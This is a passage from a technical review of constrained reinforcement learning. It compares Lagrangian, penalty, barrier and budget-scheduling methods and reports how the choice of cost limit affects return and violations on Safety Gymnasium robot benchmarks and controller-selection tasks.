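The violation-only penalty works at budgets of 25 and 15 because λ* is 1/15 at both. It fails at 5 because λ* rises to 0.4. A designer who tested only the two looser budgets would not see this failure. The safest choice is to tune β at the tightest budget the system will run under and accept larger swings and estimation error at looser budgets.

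The barrier and the augmented Lagrangian adapt because the effective weight they place on cost can rise as far as needed. However, the barrier must start from a policy that is within budget, and a policy with a cost of 20 meets a limit of 25 but not 5. This matters for any method that tightens the budget during training, including ACPO, which also uses a barrier.

Published results conflict on whether settings tuned for one limit work at another. Dai and colleagues tuned several methods on a simulated navigation task with a limit of 50, then ran them with the same settings at a limit of 25. APPO adapted to the new limit, but they concluded that P3O and the barrier method may need further tuning. Zhang and colleagues report that P3O converged to each of several limits on a different task, in which a four-legged robot runs in a circle. Liu and colleagues say that the barrier parameter t can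 stay fixed for a task when the limit changes. Both outcomes for P3O are consistent with the theory, since a coefficient will keep working if it is well above λ* at every tested limit. Each paper reports the favourable result for its own method, so independent tests would be more convincing.

Belouadah and colleagues propose setting the strength of the correction, α, to the violation divided by the budget d, with a maximum of 1. A violation of 5 then gives α = 0.2 at d = 25 and α = 1 at d = 5. The correction is therefore stronger under a tight budget, but it depends only on the relative violation and not on how steep the frontier is.

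### Solving for the constraint at each update

Achiam and his co-authors avoid choosing a coefficient in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). Their method, CPO, builds the limit into every policy update. *TRC* (2023), a later paper on tail-risk limits, sets out the procedure:

1. Use episodes from the current policy to estimate how changes in its action probabilities would affect return and cost.
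2. Approximate both as linear functions of the policy's parameters, and the KL divergence from the current policy as a quadratic function.
3. Choose the parameters with the highest estimated return, subject to an estimated cost within the limit and an average KL divergence of at most δ.

The cap on KL divergence defines a trust region, within which the approximations should be reasonably accurate. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the estimated return matches the true return in value and slope at the current policy, but the match can worsen as the policy moves away. CPO computes a new multiplier for each of these small problems, so it has no λ accumulated from earlier updates that must be brought back down. Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change the chosen parameters.

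CPO's guarantee on the worst-case violation after each update is loose. Under the bound that Zhang and colleagues restate from the CPO paper, the cost can exceed the limit by up to √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)². Here ε is the largest change, over all states, that the new policy's actions make to the expected future cost when judged by the old policy's values. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee adds nothing in this case.

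The small problem may also have no solution if the current policy is far over budget, and CPO then needs a separate recovery step. CPO's updates also require second-order calculations that the penalty methods avoid. In the apples-and-bombs test with a limit of one bomb, Liu and colleagues found that CPO's average rose from about 0.8 bombs to the limit. Once the constraint holds, lowering the cost further doesn't improve CPO's objective, so CPO uses any part of the budget that helps the return.

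CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimisation) uses no penalty coefficient. It takes a step to increase return when the measured cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, and a step to reduce cost otherwise. For the robot mixing A and B at d = 5, with equal step sizes and no tolerance, about two sevenths of the steps reduce cost. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises this share to four fifths and makes each overshoot up to ten times larger, but the cost still hovers around the limit. No coefficient has to exceed λ*, because the steps that reduce cost don't use the reward gradient.

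## Simulator experiments with a fixed budget

A tighter budget needs a higher multiplier, but researchers cannot predict from theory alone how much return a neural-network policy will lose. This depends on the task and the learning algorithm, so they have to measure it. Most of their experiments use a single budget per task, which makes the budget's effect hard to isolate.

### The benchmarks and the limit of 25

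In 2023, Jiaming Ji and colleagues released Safety Gymnasium, a larger successor to Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym. Most of the experiments below use two groups of Safety Gymnasium tasks.

In the navigation tasks, a robot moves on a flat floor among hazards. It has to reach a goal (Goal), press the right button (Button), push a box to a target (Push) or run in a circle without leaving a safe area (Circle). Task names combine the robot, the task and a difficulty level. For example, PointGoal1 is the easier Goal task for the Point robot, which can turn and move forwards or backwards. In the velocity tasks, a jointed robot such as Hopper, HalfCheetah or Ant runs forward as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit.

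Harder navigation tasks merge several kinds of event into one cost. In CarGoal2, the robot incurs cost for entering hazard zones, touching vases and setting vases in motion. Moghimi and Ávila Pires measured these parts separately. Under loose limits, they averaged 13.7, 2.2 and 14.3 per episode. These sum to 30.2, but the benchmark's own total was 27.9, which suggests that two events in the same step can count as one. With a single budget, a designer also cannot tell which kind of accident used it up.

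Ji and colleagues set the cost limit at 25, as Ray and colleagues did, and most later papers use the same limit. It is stricter in some tasks than in others. In the experiments of Spoor and colleagues, lightly penalised policies had costs of somewhat over 40 in PointGoal1, around 200 in PointCircle1 and around 1,000 in several velocity tasks. Meeting a limit of 25 therefore requires cutting the cost by roughly half in PointGoal1 and by more than 97% in those velocity tasks.

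Published scores are normally undiscounted totals, but the value estimates used to train the policy are usually discounted. Some papers also change the simulator's time step or turn off its random layouts. Moghimi and Ávila Pires warn that such changes can substantially affect the achievable return and cost, so scores from those papers are not directly comparable with those on the standard tasks.

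In the 2019 experiments by Ray and colleagues, simple Lagrangian algorithms matched or beat more elaborate methods, which established the Lagrangian approach as a strong baseline. Stooke and colleagues examined the multiplier itself, which the earlier study had not done. In 2020 they varied the three PID gains and found that training was steadier than with the ordinary update. Neither study measured the best achievable return across a range of costs, so neither could show how far an automatic update fell short of it.

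### Measuring the return–cost frontier

Spoor and colleagues mapped this frontier for eight Safety Gymnasium tasks: Circle, Goal, Button and Push with the Point robot, and the velocity tasks for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. For each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They plotted average return against average cost over the last 5% of training.

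At each of two cost limits, they also trained three methods: a fixed multiplier chosen for that limit, the ordinary multiplier update (PPO-Lagrangian) and a PID update. The limits were 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for velocity. With ten random seeds for every setting, this came to 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each, which took about 57,000 processor-core hours in total. Few groups have the computing resources to do this for every new method, which helps to explain why single-limit tests are so common.

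The frontiers have different shapes. In PointCircle1 the curve is steep at low cost and then nearly flat. In PointButton1 the slope is about the same throughout. In Hopper the curve is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

Hopper's curve becomes steeper in places as the budget grows, so it cannot be the exact frontier, which is concave. The measured curve need not be concave because it joins the smoothed averages of imperfect training runs. It shows what PPO achieved with these settings, and better policies may exist.

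The table shows the ordinary update's results at both limits. The last column gives the fixed multiplier at which the smoothed cost curve crosses each limit, which is the study's estimate of λ*.

| Task | Limits | Return | Cost | Estimated λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10 and 25 | 42.4 and 41.8 | 9.6 and 19.9 | 1.07 and 0.80 |
| PointGoal1 | 10 and 25 | 6.6 and 22.8 | 9.1 and 25.5 | 4.67 and 2.31 |
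| PointButton1 | 10 and 25 | 0.5 and 5.6 | 7.8 and 26.7 | 7.95 and 4.33 |
| PointPush1 | 10 and 25 | 0.6 and 4.4 | 8.9 and 25.4 | 2.24 and 0.73 |
| Hopper | 25 and 400 | 1,683 and 1,683 | 24.5 and 357.8 | 1.11 and 0.07 |
| Walker2d | 25 and 400 | 3,128 and 3,400 | 22.6 and 381.7 | 1.19 and 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 and 400 | 2,746 and 2,940 | 22.3 and 315.4 | 1.70 and 0.79 |
| Ant | 25 and 400 | 3,387 and 2,727 | 27.8 and 323.5 | 1.28 and 0.61 |

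In PointGoal1, raising the limit from 10 to 25 more than tripled the return. The policy gained 16.2 units of return for 16.5 more units of cost, or about 1 unit of return per unit of cost. In PointCircle1, the same change had almost no effect on return, because return rises little with cost in the range where both limits lie. A fixed multiplier achieved a return of 43.4 at a cost of 3.9, and the best result at a limit of 25 was a return of 46.1 at a cost of 23.4, a gain of only 0.14 units of return per extra unit of cost.

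Spoor and colleagues place the bend in PointCircle1's frontier at a cost of about 20, but in these figures most of the rise seems to come before that. The ordinary update's fall in return, from 42.4 to 41.8, is well within the noise, since the standard deviation across seeds was 10.3 at the looser limit.

The estimated λ* is higher at the tighter limit in all eight tasks, as concavity predicts. Its size is harder to interpret, because the study used Stooke and colleagues' gradient rescaling, which should make λ* equal to 1 at any smooth optimum if the gradients are exact. The estimates for Goal and Button are far higher, at 2.3 to 8.0. Noise is a possible reason: it makes the measured cost gradient look longer than it is, so the rescaling shrinks the penalty too much and λ has to compensate. (Hopper's 0.07 lies below the lowest multiplier in the sweep, so it deserves little confidence.)

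The slopes are also hard to compare between groups of tasks. Spoor and colleagues describe the velocity tasks as more restrictive because their frontiers are generally steeper, but they acknowledge that the scales of return and cost differ. Returns on the velocity tasks are in the thousands, which alone makes the curves steeper.

### Where the automatic updates missed their limits

The PID update's average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 combinations of task and limit. The largest relative excess was in PointGoal1, where the cost was 27.5 against a limit of 10. The other six were PointGoal1 at a limit of 25 (average cost 30.8), PointButton1 at 10 (15.6), PointPush1 at 10 (10.7), Hopper at 25 (26.6), and Walker2d at 25 (29.8) and 400 (417.8). The ordinary update exceeded the limit in 4 combinations, by at most 2.8.

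No method was best in every combination of task and cost limit. Among results with an average cost within the limit, the ordinary update had the highest return in seven combinations, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. The ranking also changed with the limit. The ordinary update did better than PID in all four navigation tasks at a limit of 10, but PID did better in three of them at 25.

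A test at a single limit could therefore have favoured either update. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at least two limits per task, one on a steep part of the frontier and one on a flatter part, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal1 or 20 and 150 for PointCircle1. Their list does not include the customary limit of 25.

The study tested PID control with only one set of gains (K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0). By the published formulas, an excess cost of 17.5 raises λ by about 0.6 per update under the ordinary rule, with its step size of 0.035, but raises the integral term of the PID rule by only 0.00175. A PID run would need over 570 such updates to raise λ by 1, and a whole run has about 1,750 updates if λ changes once per 20,000-step batch. This slow response may be why PID's cost in PointGoal1 was nearly the same at both limits. Higher gains might have removed the misses, so the comparison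 is better evidence about these settings than about PID control in general.

A fixed multiplier was no safer, even when the researchers chose it from the measured curve. It exceeded the limit in seven combinations. In PointCircle1, its cost was 4.8, far below the limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the smoothing of the frontier. A sharp drop in cost near λ = 0.8, like those of the four-route robot, could have the same effect, because high-cost and low-cost runs can average 25 even if hardly any single run has a cost of 25.

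Results also varied widely between seeds. In Ant at a limit of 400, PID's average return was 2,204 with a standard deviation of 4,392. In HalfCheetah at the same limit, the fixed multiplier's average cost was 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so some runs probably went far over the limit even though the average was within it. The ordinary update's lower return in Ant at the looser limit also had a large spread. The best achievable return cannot fall when the budget grows, so any real decline must come from training.

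### The frontier depends on the learner

All the main Leiden results use PPO. In a smaller test with five seeds and 15 fixed multipliers on PointCircle1, Spoor and colleagues replaced PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. SAC's frontier had a different shape, and PPO had the better trade-off.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires provide stronger evidence of the same dependence. As a baseline for their own method, they trained a plain Lagrangian version of SAC separately at budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25 in 22 tasks, with five seeds each. Its critics predict the whole distribution of future returns and costs. In navigation tasks, the value estimates combine ten steps of real experience with a prediction of what follows. The table shows average returns for some of the tasks, with costs in brackets.

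| Task | Budget 0 | Budget 5 | Budget 15 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | −0.6 (8.2) | 26.8 (4.2) | 27.9 (17.2) | 28.5 (26.2) |
| PointGoal2 | −0.5 (14.9) | −0.4 (15.4) | 2.0 (14.0) | 14.4 (21.0) |
| PointButton1 | −0.9 (3.1) | 7.6 (5.2) | 16.0 (18.1) | 21.4 (29.8) |
| PointCircle1 | 47.1 (0.1) | 51.3 (7.4) | 51.3 (6.5) | 52.2 (54.9) |
| HalfCheetah | 3,038 (0.0) | 3,044 (0.0) | 3,062 (0.1) | 3,074 (0.0) |

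The PointGoal1 results are very different from those in the Leiden study. This learner had a return of 26.8 at a cost of 4.2, while PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 22.8 at a cost of 25.5 and only 6.6 at a cost of 9.1. The task therefore does not force a large loss of return between budgets of 25 and 10. The steep drop in return in the Leiden data comes from PPO with those settings, although it still matters to anyone who uses them.

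An overshooting multiplier cannot fully explain PPO's poor return at a limit of 10, because policies trained with λ fixed at 4.67 did no better, with a return of 5.8. A heavy penalty from the first update may have stopped the robot from learning to reach the goal at all, though the experiments did not test this directly.

On the harder task, PointGoal2, the SAC learner's reward did fall sharply between budgets of 25 and 15. At budgets of 0 and 5, the robot earned no reward and still had a cost of about 15. These stricter budgets made it no safer and no better at the task than a budget of 15 did.

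With a budget of zero, the baseline had returns between −2.4 and 1.5 on twelve of the sixteen navigation tasks (all except the Circle tasks). The tasks allow better results at low cost. In PointGoal1, the paper's main method, which differs from the baseline in several ways, had a return of 20.6 at a cost of 1.9. The baseline's low returns may come from the multiplier update, because an early increase in λ is practically irreversible when d = 0. Without a record of λ during the baseline's training, this explanation remains a plausible guess.

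At the other extreme, the HalfCheetah robot hardly broke the speed limit under any budget, so changing the budget made almost no difference. In the Leiden study, fixed multipliers in the same task led to costs from near zero to around 1,000, so whether the limit matters at all can depend on the training set-up.

Many episodes can also exceed the budget even when the average cost is within it. In CarGoal1 with a budget of 25, the SAC baseline had an average cost of 19.2, but 29% of its episodes had a cost above 25, and those episodes averaged 48.

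### Training at 5 instead of 25

Because single runs often exceed the limit, Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested this in an appendix with PPOSaute, a method that includes the remaining budget in the policy's input and adds a penalty to the reward when the budget runs out. They trained it at budgets of 5 and 25 in the same 22 tasks.

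The lower budget reduced the average cost in every task, but the cost met the new limit in only five, all of them velocity tasks. In the sixteen navigation tasks, the cost ranged from 6.1 to 18.1. The return was generally the same or lower. In PointGoal1, it fell from 6.2 to 3.7 as the cost fell from 21.1 to 9.6. In CarGoal1, it fell from 9.6 to 3.7 as the cost fell from 22.6 to 11.2.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires report clear improvements in return only in Swimmer and Walker2d, and even these are uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for the two budgets overlap in both environments. In Walker2d, the return rose from 2,065 to 3,023, but the interval at the looser budget was ±1,382. A few failed runs at a budget of 25 could explain both improvements.

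The stricter setting worked better as a safety margin than the count of five suggests. The average cost was over 25 in six of the 22 navigation tasks with a training budget of 25, but below 25 in all of them with a budget of 5. However, return in those six tasks was below 1 at either budget, so the margin could not reduce it much. Designers need to know how much return they would lose in a task the robot can actually do, and the results from PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 suggest that the loss can be around half.

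### Changing the budget when choosing between existing controllers

A simpler problem allows a more exact measurement of λ*. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) studied a simulated quadrotor with six existing controllers. Before each flight, the learner observes the drone's starting state and payload and picks one controller to fly it to a height of one metre. Faster controllers track the target better but overshoot it more. The cost is the overshoot, and the budget limits its average.

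The learner selects among six choices for each of 600 possible starting conditions, without training a flight policy or altering the controllers. The best selection rule therefore comes from a finite linear programme, much like the shares of episodes in the four-route example. The results show how the budget changes the best trade-off, and failures in neural-network training do not affect them.

Tightening the overshoot budget from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised λ* from 0.11 to 6.04, a factor of 55, and raised the lowest achievable tracking loss from 0.116 to 0.292. Both budgets are near the ends of the useful range, because a learner that ignores overshoot averages about 2.0 cm and always choosing the controller with the least expected overshoot still gives 0.44 cm. Most of the relative change in λ* occurs between 2 cm and 1.75 cm, where λ* reaches 1.16.

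A second test used eight thermostat schedules for a simulated building, with cost measured as thermal discomfort in kelvin-hours per day. Reducing the budget from 30 to 2, a factor of 15, raised λ* only from 0.10 to 0.34. The fourfold reduction for the quadrotor had a far larger effect on λ*, so the percentage change in a budget is a poor guide to how much the multiplier must change.

The learning algorithm in this study resets the penalty weight before each flight, using its current estimates and a cap. With budgets of 1, 1.5 and 2 cm, the average overshoot settled at the budget within a few thousand flights without retuning. With a budget of 0.5 cm, it was within 0.05 cm of the budget after 20,000 flights but had not yet settled there.

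Pandit and colleagues also tested caps below λ*. In the building, with a budget of 10 and λ* = 0.31, a cap of 0.1 left discomfort near 29 for the whole run, while caps of 5 and 10 brought discomfort close to the budget. These results directly support the condition that a violation-only penalty must exceed λ*. A cap of 100 was much too high, but its drawback was smaller, as the learner explored more and used slightly more energy.

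### Benchmark scores for multiplier and penalty methods

Moghimi and Ávila Pires ran seven existing methods from the OmniSafe library on the 22 tasks, all with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The table shows the number of tasks in which each method's average cost was over the limit. TD3 is another algorithm that reuses stored experience, and PPO-ET ends an episode once its cost exceeds the limit.

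| Method | Tasks over the limit, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| PPO with the ordinary multiplier update | 10 |
| SAC with the ordinary update | 13 |
| SAC with the PID update | 11 |
| TD3 with the ordinary update | 16 |
| TD3 with the PID update | 9 |
| PPOSaute | 6 |
| PPO-ET | 5 |

The size of a violation is more informative than these counts. Because of noise, a method whose cost settled exactly at the limit would still be slightly over it in about half the tasks. PPO-ET never exceeded the limit by more than 0.9, while PPO-Lagrangian reached 52.7 in CarButton2. SAC with the ordinary update averaged 146 in HalfCheetah, compared with 3.0 for SAC with PID.

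PID had fewer violations than the ordinary update with both SAC and TD3, the reverse of the Leiden result with PPO. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the base algorithms and settings differ and this comparison covers only one limit. Together, though, they make it hard to defend a claim that either update is better in general.

The scores also show a trade-off between return and compliance. PPO-Lagrangian had a higher average return than PPOSaute in 19 tasks, a lower return in two tasks and the same return in one, but it went over the limit more often. Differences between base learners can be much larger. In PointPush1, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 1.3 at a cost of 24.3, while the SAC baseline described above had a return of 20.2 at a cost of 26.3. Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge that standard techniques such as distributional critics and ten-step estimates account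 for part of the gains over existing methods.

Among the other penalty methods, P3O and APPO have both been tested at more than one limit, with the conflicting results described earlier. PPOSaute's results at limits of 5 and 25 are useful partly because they come from researchers who did not design it, although they used it as a baseline for their own method.

The multiplier updates from 2026 also have promising scores, but they provide little evidence about the effect of the budget. Zhang and colleagues, whose update estimates and cancels disturbances (ADRC), report up to 74% fewer violations, 89% smaller violations and 67% lower average cost on OmniSafe benchmarks. These are best-case reductions, and the headline figures do not separate results by limit. A lower average cost is also not an improvement in itself if the policy was already within budget.

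Yu and colleagues tested their memoryless update, SDLA, on HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent observes first-person images. Combined with PPO, SDLA had a higher average reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while staying within the cost limit, and in 4 of those its cost was also lower than the human baseline's. HASARD's protocol sets a cost limit of 5 for three of its environments and 50 for the rest, so comparing the two limits also means comparing different tasks.

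Pandit and colleagues compared their selection method with two others that accumulate past violations, one of them a Lagrangian update. The other two had six to nine times as much total violation. This total counts only excess cost, so cautious episodes could not offset violations. In the quadrotor task, their method settled within about 1,000 flights, while the other two took about 10,000. They ran this comparison at one budget per task, 1.75 cm for the quadrotor and 10 kelvin-hours for the building. They tested only their own method across the full range of budgets, so the size of its advantage at a tight budget is unknown.

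## Simulator experiments that change the budget during training

The best policy for a budget d does not depend on the budgets used earlier in training, but a learner's final policy may, because each update starts from the policy, value estimates and multiplier that earlier updates produced. Researchers have therefore tried budget schedules, which move the budget from an initial value d₀ to d over many epochs.

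Simulator experiments have used schedules that loosen the budget during training and schedules that tighten it. Tight-to-loose schedules set the starting budget d₀ below the target budget d to reduce violations while the agent is learning. Loose-to-tight schedules set d₀ above d so that the agent can find rewarding behaviour before the limit binds.

A small example shows why the direction of the budget change could matter. Suppose a car can stand still (return 0, cost 0), drive clumsily (return 5, cost 60) or drive well (return 20, cost 20), and has to drive clumsily before it can drive well. A final limit of 25 allows driving well but not driving clumsily. Clumsy driving scores 5 − 60λ, which is worse than standing still once λ exceeds 1/12. With d₀ = 60, λ stays at zero and the car learns to drive well, which still meets the limit when the budget drops to 25. With d₀ = 10, λ rises by 50η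 after each clumsy batch and may pass 1/12 before the car learns to drive well. The car then stands still, with little cost and no reward. This lets λ fall again, so the car can try again if its policy still explores.

### Starting tight

The main method that starts with a tight budget and loosens it during training is Simmer, from *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022). They had noticed that runs with lower budgets usually had smaller bursts of cost early in training, and they suggest that a policy can quickly learn which actions are extremely unsafe. In their Safety Gym tests, the budget rises by 5 every 200 epochs, from 10 to 25. Each epoch has 53,248 steps, so the agent trains for about 32 million steps before the budget reaches 25.

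The experiment compared Simmer with the PID Lagrangian method at a fixed budget of 25, using five seeds. The cost rates in the table are average costs per 1,000-step episode over the training run.

| Task | Return, Simmer and fixed | Final cost, Simmer and fixed | Cost rate, Simmer and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.2 and 26.2 | 24.6 and 25.6 | 17.7 and 25.1 |
| PointButton1 | 10.4 and 10.5 | 24.4 and 24.0 | 18.3 and 25.6 |
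| PointPush1 | 10.3 and 10.5 | 25.9 and 23.6 | 17.7 and 22.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 24.0 and 27.5 | 25.3 and 22.7 | 17.8 and 25.5 |
| CarButton1 | 1.9 and 1.1 | 26.0 and 25.0 | 18.1 and 25.5 |
| CarPush1 | 8.0 and 6.7 | 17.6 and 19.4 | 14.4 and 20.1 |

Simmer's cost rate was 22% to 30% lower in every task. Most of this reduction follows from the schedule itself. If each of the four budgets applies for a quarter of the run, they average 17.5, so a learner that kept to them would have a cost rate of 17.5. Five of the six measured rates are between 17.7 and 18.3. The paper does not compare Simmer with a fixed budget of 17.5, which might give the same cost rate without a schedule.

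Simmer's final policies were no safer. Sootla and colleagues write that Simmer generally had lower costs and cost rates, but its final cost was lower in only two of the six tasks and slightly over 25 in three.

The returns were similar, except in CarGoal1, where Simmer's was 13% lower, and CarPush1, where it was 19% higher. The researchers tuned the two methods' proportional gains separately, and the gains differed in both of these tasks and in PointGoal1. In the three tasks where the gains were the same, the returns differed by less than one unit and the cost rate still fell by 22% to 29%. These are the cleanest comparisons, but they don't isolate the effect of the schedule, because Simmer's policy also receives the remaining budget as an input and the fixed-budget method's does not.

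Starting with a lower budget d₀ reduced the early burst of violations but did not prevent it entirely. Sootla and colleagues see no way to eliminate it without further assumptions about the environment, because an agent with no model has to encounter hazards to learn about them. They also acknowledge that Simmer needs more training data, because it learns a series of safe policies instead of one.

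In PointPush1, both with and without the schedule, some seeds reached a return of about 15 and others only about 5, although the learning curves looked stable. Sootla and colleagues conclude that training settled in local maxima and that the task needs better exploration.

### Schedulers that react to violations

A fixed schedule raises the budget even if the agent is still exceeding the current one, so Sootla and colleagues designed two schedulers that adjust the budget after each epoch.

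The first is a proportional-integral (PI) controller. It takes a reference schedule from the designer and computes the error e, the reference budget minus the measured cost. It then changes the budget by

K e + K_i Σ e,

where K and K_i are gains and the sum covers recent epochs. A further setting caps the size of each change. If the cost is below the reference, the budget rises, and if the cost is above it, the budget falls.

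The sum can build up in the same way as a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose K = 0.01 and K_i = 0.005, as in the main test by Sootla and colleagues, and the cost has been 8 below the reference for 100 epochs. The sum is then 800 and contributes 4 to the next change. If the cost jumps to 10 above the reference, the formula still gives a rise of 3.85. The full algorithm has an extra term that feeds back whatever the cap cut off the previous change, which brings the total down sooner. When Sootla and colleagues set this term to zero, the changes stayed at the cap, and violations increased because the controller no longer reacted to them.

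The second scheduler uses Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Its states are the permitted budgets, and its actions are to lower the budget by one level, keep it or raise it by one level. Its rewards depend on how the agent's cost compares with the current budget:

| Agent's cost | Lower | Keep | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above budget | 2 | −1 | −1 |
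| Near budget | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Well below budget | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The designer supplies the list of budgets but not the times to switch between them.

Sootla and colleagues tested both schedulers on a simulated pendulum that has to swing upright while avoiding a range of angles. The limit applied to every episode rather than to the average over episodes. After an initial burst of violations, both schedulers kept the number of violating episodes low, and well below that of the same learner with a fixed budget. The PI controller did better, but it started with more information because its reference schedule already contained the switching times.

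For limits on average cost, they found the schedulers unnecessary in simple tasks, because a policy given its remaining budget already had almost no violations on the pendulum. They did not test either scheduler on the robot tasks in the table above, which all used the fixed timetable.

### Starting loose

Loose-to-tight schedules address the opposite problem, in which an agent becomes safe too early and stops improving. Zhou, Sikchi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Paced Policy Optimization with Safety Constraints*, proposed tightening the limit according to the agent's progress. According to the more detailed description in *Exploring Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision Making* (Yang, 2023), the method runs PPO-Lagrangian under a relaxed limit and tightens it when the agent can easily satisfy the current one. For example, a car can learn to drive fast and then safely, instead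 of learning to avoid collisions by not moving.

In a toy optimisation problem, the ordinary Lagrangian method stops at a local optimum that satisfies the constraint but has a poor objective value. The self-paced version, as intended, first passes through solutions that break the constraint and then reaches the global optimum. In Safety Gym's Goal, Button and Push tasks, the self-paced version had higher final returns than PPO-Lagrangian in most cases and complied with the constraint to a similar degree.

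In a driving simulation, the method's advantage in return grew with the speed the car had to maintain. At the highest speeds, such as 5 m/s, it did not converge to a policy that met the safety limit, so a higher return at those speeds does not count as success.

*Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) uses a simpler schedule. The limit starts at 2d and falls linearly to d over 50 epochs. With d = 25, it falls from 50 to 25, by 0.5 per epoch. Each epoch has 30,000 steps, so the schedule covers 1.5 million of the run's 10 million steps.

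Their learner multiplies the reward by a weight that depends on C, the episode's cost so far plus a prediction of its future cost. Apart from a constant that is almost exactly one, the weight is

1 − 3^(C − d).

The weight is close to 1 while C is well below the limit, 0 at the limit and steeply negative beyond it. An inaccurate prediction early in training can therefore severely distort the reward. Suppose an episode has cost 15 so far and the untrained predictor predicts another 25, so that C = 40. This leaves the reward almost unchanged under a limit of 50, but under a limit of 25 the weight is about −14 million. Zhang and Guo give this over-penalisation as one reason for the schedule and early exploration as the other.

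They also ran the method with the limit fixed at 25 throughout. In PointGoal1, the fixed version earned much less reward early in training. In PointGoal2, which has more hazards, its reward was significantly lower and varied more between runs. This is one of the few tests in which the learner, the amount of data and the final limit all stay the same, so it is good evidence that d₀ can matter. But each average covers only three runs, and a method with a less extreme penalty might not need to start with a loose limit.

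Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, loosen the limit on estimated cost inside CPO's policy update. Their version, ESB-CPO, gives extra weight to actions that lead to states where the episode is already over budget. The added weight is

α(1 − β)/(1 − α) · V_C,

where V_C is the expected future cost from such a state. β is 1 within budget and falls towards 0 as the overspend grows, while α is close to 1 at the start of training and then declines. For a state with V_C = 10 and β = 0.5, the added weight is 45 at α = 0.9 and 0.56 at α = 0.1.

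A policy change that makes these actions rarer counts as a larger cost reduction than it would under CPO. The difference is the extra safety budget, which the update can use to take risks elsewhere. A change that makes the actions more common faces a tighter limit than under CPO, so ESB-CPO still restricts some changes early in training. In the printed formula, α cannot fall below tanh(k), where k is a positive setting. Unless k is very small, the extra budget can therefore fade only if the policy stops overspending, and it does end close to zero in the paper's plots.

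In a task where a simulated drone flies in a circle, ESB-CPO's early returns and costs were close to those of TRPO, an algorithm that ignores cost. ESB-CPO's cost then fell gradually to the limit. In another task, Xu and colleagues set the limit for a four-legged robot close to TRPO's average cost, so that it hardly constrained the final policy. ESB-CPO ended with about the same return as TRPO, but some methods with a constant limit did much worse. A limit can apparently hold back learning even when it would hardly constrain the best policy.

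Xu and colleagues tried removing the extra budget in two tasks, drone flying and box pushing, and the return fell considerably in both. But the full method also had slightly higher costs, so some of its added return may come from incurring more cost rather than from better exploration.

### Alternating between reward and cost

The extra budget and the straight-line schedule both need settings that control how the limit tightens. Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead derive each new budget from what the policy has achieved. Their method, ACPO, starts with a generous budget and alternates between two problems:

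1. Maximise the return with the cost at or below the current budget. Record the return reached as g.
2. Minimise the cost with the return at or above g. Use the cost reached as the next budget.

Suppose the four-route robot has a budget of 30 and the first stage stops early, with the robot always taking route D for a return of 9. The second stage then searches for a policy with the same return and a lower cost. It finds the half-and-half mixture of B and C, whose cost is 25, so the budget falls by 5.

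Once the policy is on the return–cost frontier, neither stage can improve it. If the cost still differs from the final limit d, a third stage moves the budget towards d by a fixed fraction of the difference. When the budget must fall, this stage also switches to the nearest policy that satisfies the new budget. With d = 15 and a fraction of one half, the robot's budget falls from 25 to 20, and its best return falls from 9 to 8.67. When the policy is far too cautious, ACPO only raises the budget.

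Ma and colleagues prove limits on how much the return can fall and the budget can rise from one round to the next. These limits are CPO's worst-case bound multiplied by the number of updates in a round. In the earlier CPO example, the bound was 140 per update, so ten updates would allow the budget to rise by 1,400. The theorem does not cover the third stage.

Their implementation solves each stage with the logarithmic barrier of Liu, Ding and Liu, so the fairest comparison is with that barrier at a fixed budget. For a budget of 25, the table shows average returns over five seeds, with costs in brackets.

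| Task | ACPO | Barrier with a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 26.5 (26.9) | 25.5 (27.5) |
| CarCircle1 | 14.0 (24.3) | 13.9 (26.8) |
| PointGoal1 | 22.4 (26.7) | 20.8 (27.9) |
| PointCircle1 | 27.1 (1.1) | 31.5 (6.2) |

ACPO had a slightly higher return and a slightly lower cost in the first three tasks, but the differences in return are smaller than the spread between seeds. In PointCircle1 its return was lower than that of the fixed-budget method, and its final cost was only 1.1 against a limit of 25. Ma and colleagues suggest that the task is too simple for extra exploration to help much, which would explain the lack of a gain but not the lower return. ACPO is meant to correct excessive caution by raising the budget, but this correction evidently did not work in time.

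The clearest result in ACPO's favour comes from a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, that has to follow velocity commands. It has eight kinds of cost, each with a budget of 2, but only three of them conflict with the reward. Every method met all the limits. The episode rewards, scaled by the maximum episode length of 1,000 steps, were:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| ACPO | 0.93 ± 0.02 |
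| Barrier with a budget that only tightens | 0.86 ± 0.03 |
| Barrier with a fixed budget | 0.85 ± 0.03 |
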